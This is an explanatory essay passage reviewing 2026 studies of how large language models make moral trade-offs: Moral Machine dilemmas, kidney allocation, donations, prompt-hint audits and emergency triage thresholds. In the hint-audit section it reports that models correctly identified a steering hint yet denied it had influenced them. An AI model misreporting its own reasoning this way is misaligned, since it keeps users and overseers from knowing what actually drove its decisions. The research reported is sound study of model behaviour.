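In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of large language models, including GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, mostly from 2024 and 2025. For each model, he calculated the same nine preferences that Awad and colleagues had measured in people, then worked out how far the whole set was from the human averages. A model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, was typically about 21% closer to those averages. At that rate, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Size explained about half of the variation in distance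 between models.

A model whose preferences are closer to people's isn't necessarily better, since the human averages include a preference for the rich. Its total distance from those averages could also shrink while its distance on age grows, because the total includes eight other preferences.

Models also disagree with themselves less than people disagree with each other. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose between two patients for a kidney. Both people and models tended to favor the younger patient. But people went against the majority about 17% of the time, while the models compared on this measure did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they had the option. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that newer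 models such as GPT-5.1 give nearly certain answers where older ones were more divided. A model that followed the majority this consistently would make the same decision nearly every time, even when the public was closely divided.

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and some let users switch this on or off. In Takemoto's tests, models that reasoned at length made choices closer to people's, mainly when the models were small. But in *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, five imaginary dollars to allocate, and on average they gave more to a single described victim than to a group known only through statistics. Telling models to think step by step nearly tripled this difference, from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations, although some models built for reasoning showed the opposite preference. These were donations,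 so the results don't show whom a model would rescue, but a detail like Spooner's description of Sarah as "somebody's baby" might affect such a model.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which directly compares instant and thinking modes in five leading models, raises the further problem that later models may see published dilemmas in training. A good result could then reflect memory.

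### Adding one sentence to the question

If a model has a stable weight for a child's life, a passing remark shouldn't change it much. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models chose which of two groups, each of one to ten people, to save from death. The groups differed in age, sex, wealth, nationality or handedness.

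The researchers asked each question without a hint, then with a hint favoring one group, then with the same hint favoring the other. One hint was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group. Another gave three examples in which the smaller group was saved. On average, a hint moved the choice rate by 15 percentage points. Asking the original question again moved it by only 1.1 points, so random variation explains little of the change.

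Some hints had the opposite of their intended effect. DeepSeek, with reasoning on, usually saved six old people rather than five young ones. With a hint in favor of the young, it chose the young in five of eight attempts, but with a hint in favor of the old, it chose the young in six of eight. Eight attempts are too few to show much alone, but across all the rescue questions, about 18% of the statistically significant effects were in the opposite direction from the hint. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the figure was 75%. When asked about such cases afterward, models usually identified the hint correctly but denied that it had affected them.

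A model that appeared neutral could still be easier to push in one direction than the other. In 44% of the rescue conditions where a model had shown no clear preference without a hint, it responded unequally to the two opposite hints. A regulator who tested models only without hints would miss this difference.

Reasoning made models less sensitive to emotional appeals and to the user's stated preference but much more sensitive to examples, so their answers still depended on the prompt.

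### Unstated priorities in emergency triage

None of those five models is newer than December 2025, and their successors may behave differently. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, July 2026) tested how newer models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, decide whether a patient needs emergency care. It found that they apply priorities nobody had stated, but it didn't compare people of different ages.

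The researchers asked each model for the chance that a patient had an emergency and, separately, whether to send the patient to hospital. If missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as a needless visit, the model should send anyone whose chance is above this threshold:

threshold = 1 / (1 + r)

With an *r* of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with an *r* of 10 it is about 9%. The researchers could work out the *r* a model seemed to be using by comparing its estimates with its decisions. The *r* varied between models and with the amount of reasoning.

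An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognized only 48% of emergencies in a set of written cases. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, and found it good at judging which patients were in more danger. Telling it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than a needless visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless visits. They couldn't reproduce the service exactly, and the lack of stated priorities didn't explain the whole shortfall.

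The same method could reveal the weight a model gives a child. A tester could ask it for Spooner's and Sarah's chances of survival, then ask whom to save. If the model gave 45% and 11% but chose Sarah, it would be acting as though her life had more than 4.1 times the weight of his. This would distinguish a model that gives children more weight from one that overestimates their chances.

### A stable value or an effect of wording

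In tests so far, models' answers have been too consistent to be random. They rarely prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, and they barely change when someone repeats a question. But those tests keep the wording fixed, and the preference often changes when the wording does, so an exchange rate describes a model together with a prompt. People's answers also depend to some extent on how the question is asked, since they changed when people were given the option to treat everyone equally.

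If a model's weight for children were stable, engineers could measure it during design and decide whether to keep it, replace it, or remove it to comply with a law such as Germany's. If the weight depends on wording, there may be no single number to measure, and engineers would need to test the model with every kind of text that might reach it, including what passengers say. To a language model, Spooner's plea for Sarah would be a hint like those in the experiment. It could make the model more likely to save her, make it less likely to, or have no effect.

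A machine with a second to act also can't average its answers to eight different wordings of the question. It may not have time to reason at length either, so tests of a model in its thinking mode could be a poor guide to how it would act on the road.

An engineer could put an explicit weight in the prompt, as Yamin and colleagues did when they told models how bad a missed emergency would be. But models didn't always follow such instructions fully. Claude Fable 5, for example, adjusted in the right direction but by too little. If told to count one child as two adults, it might count the child as only one and a half.
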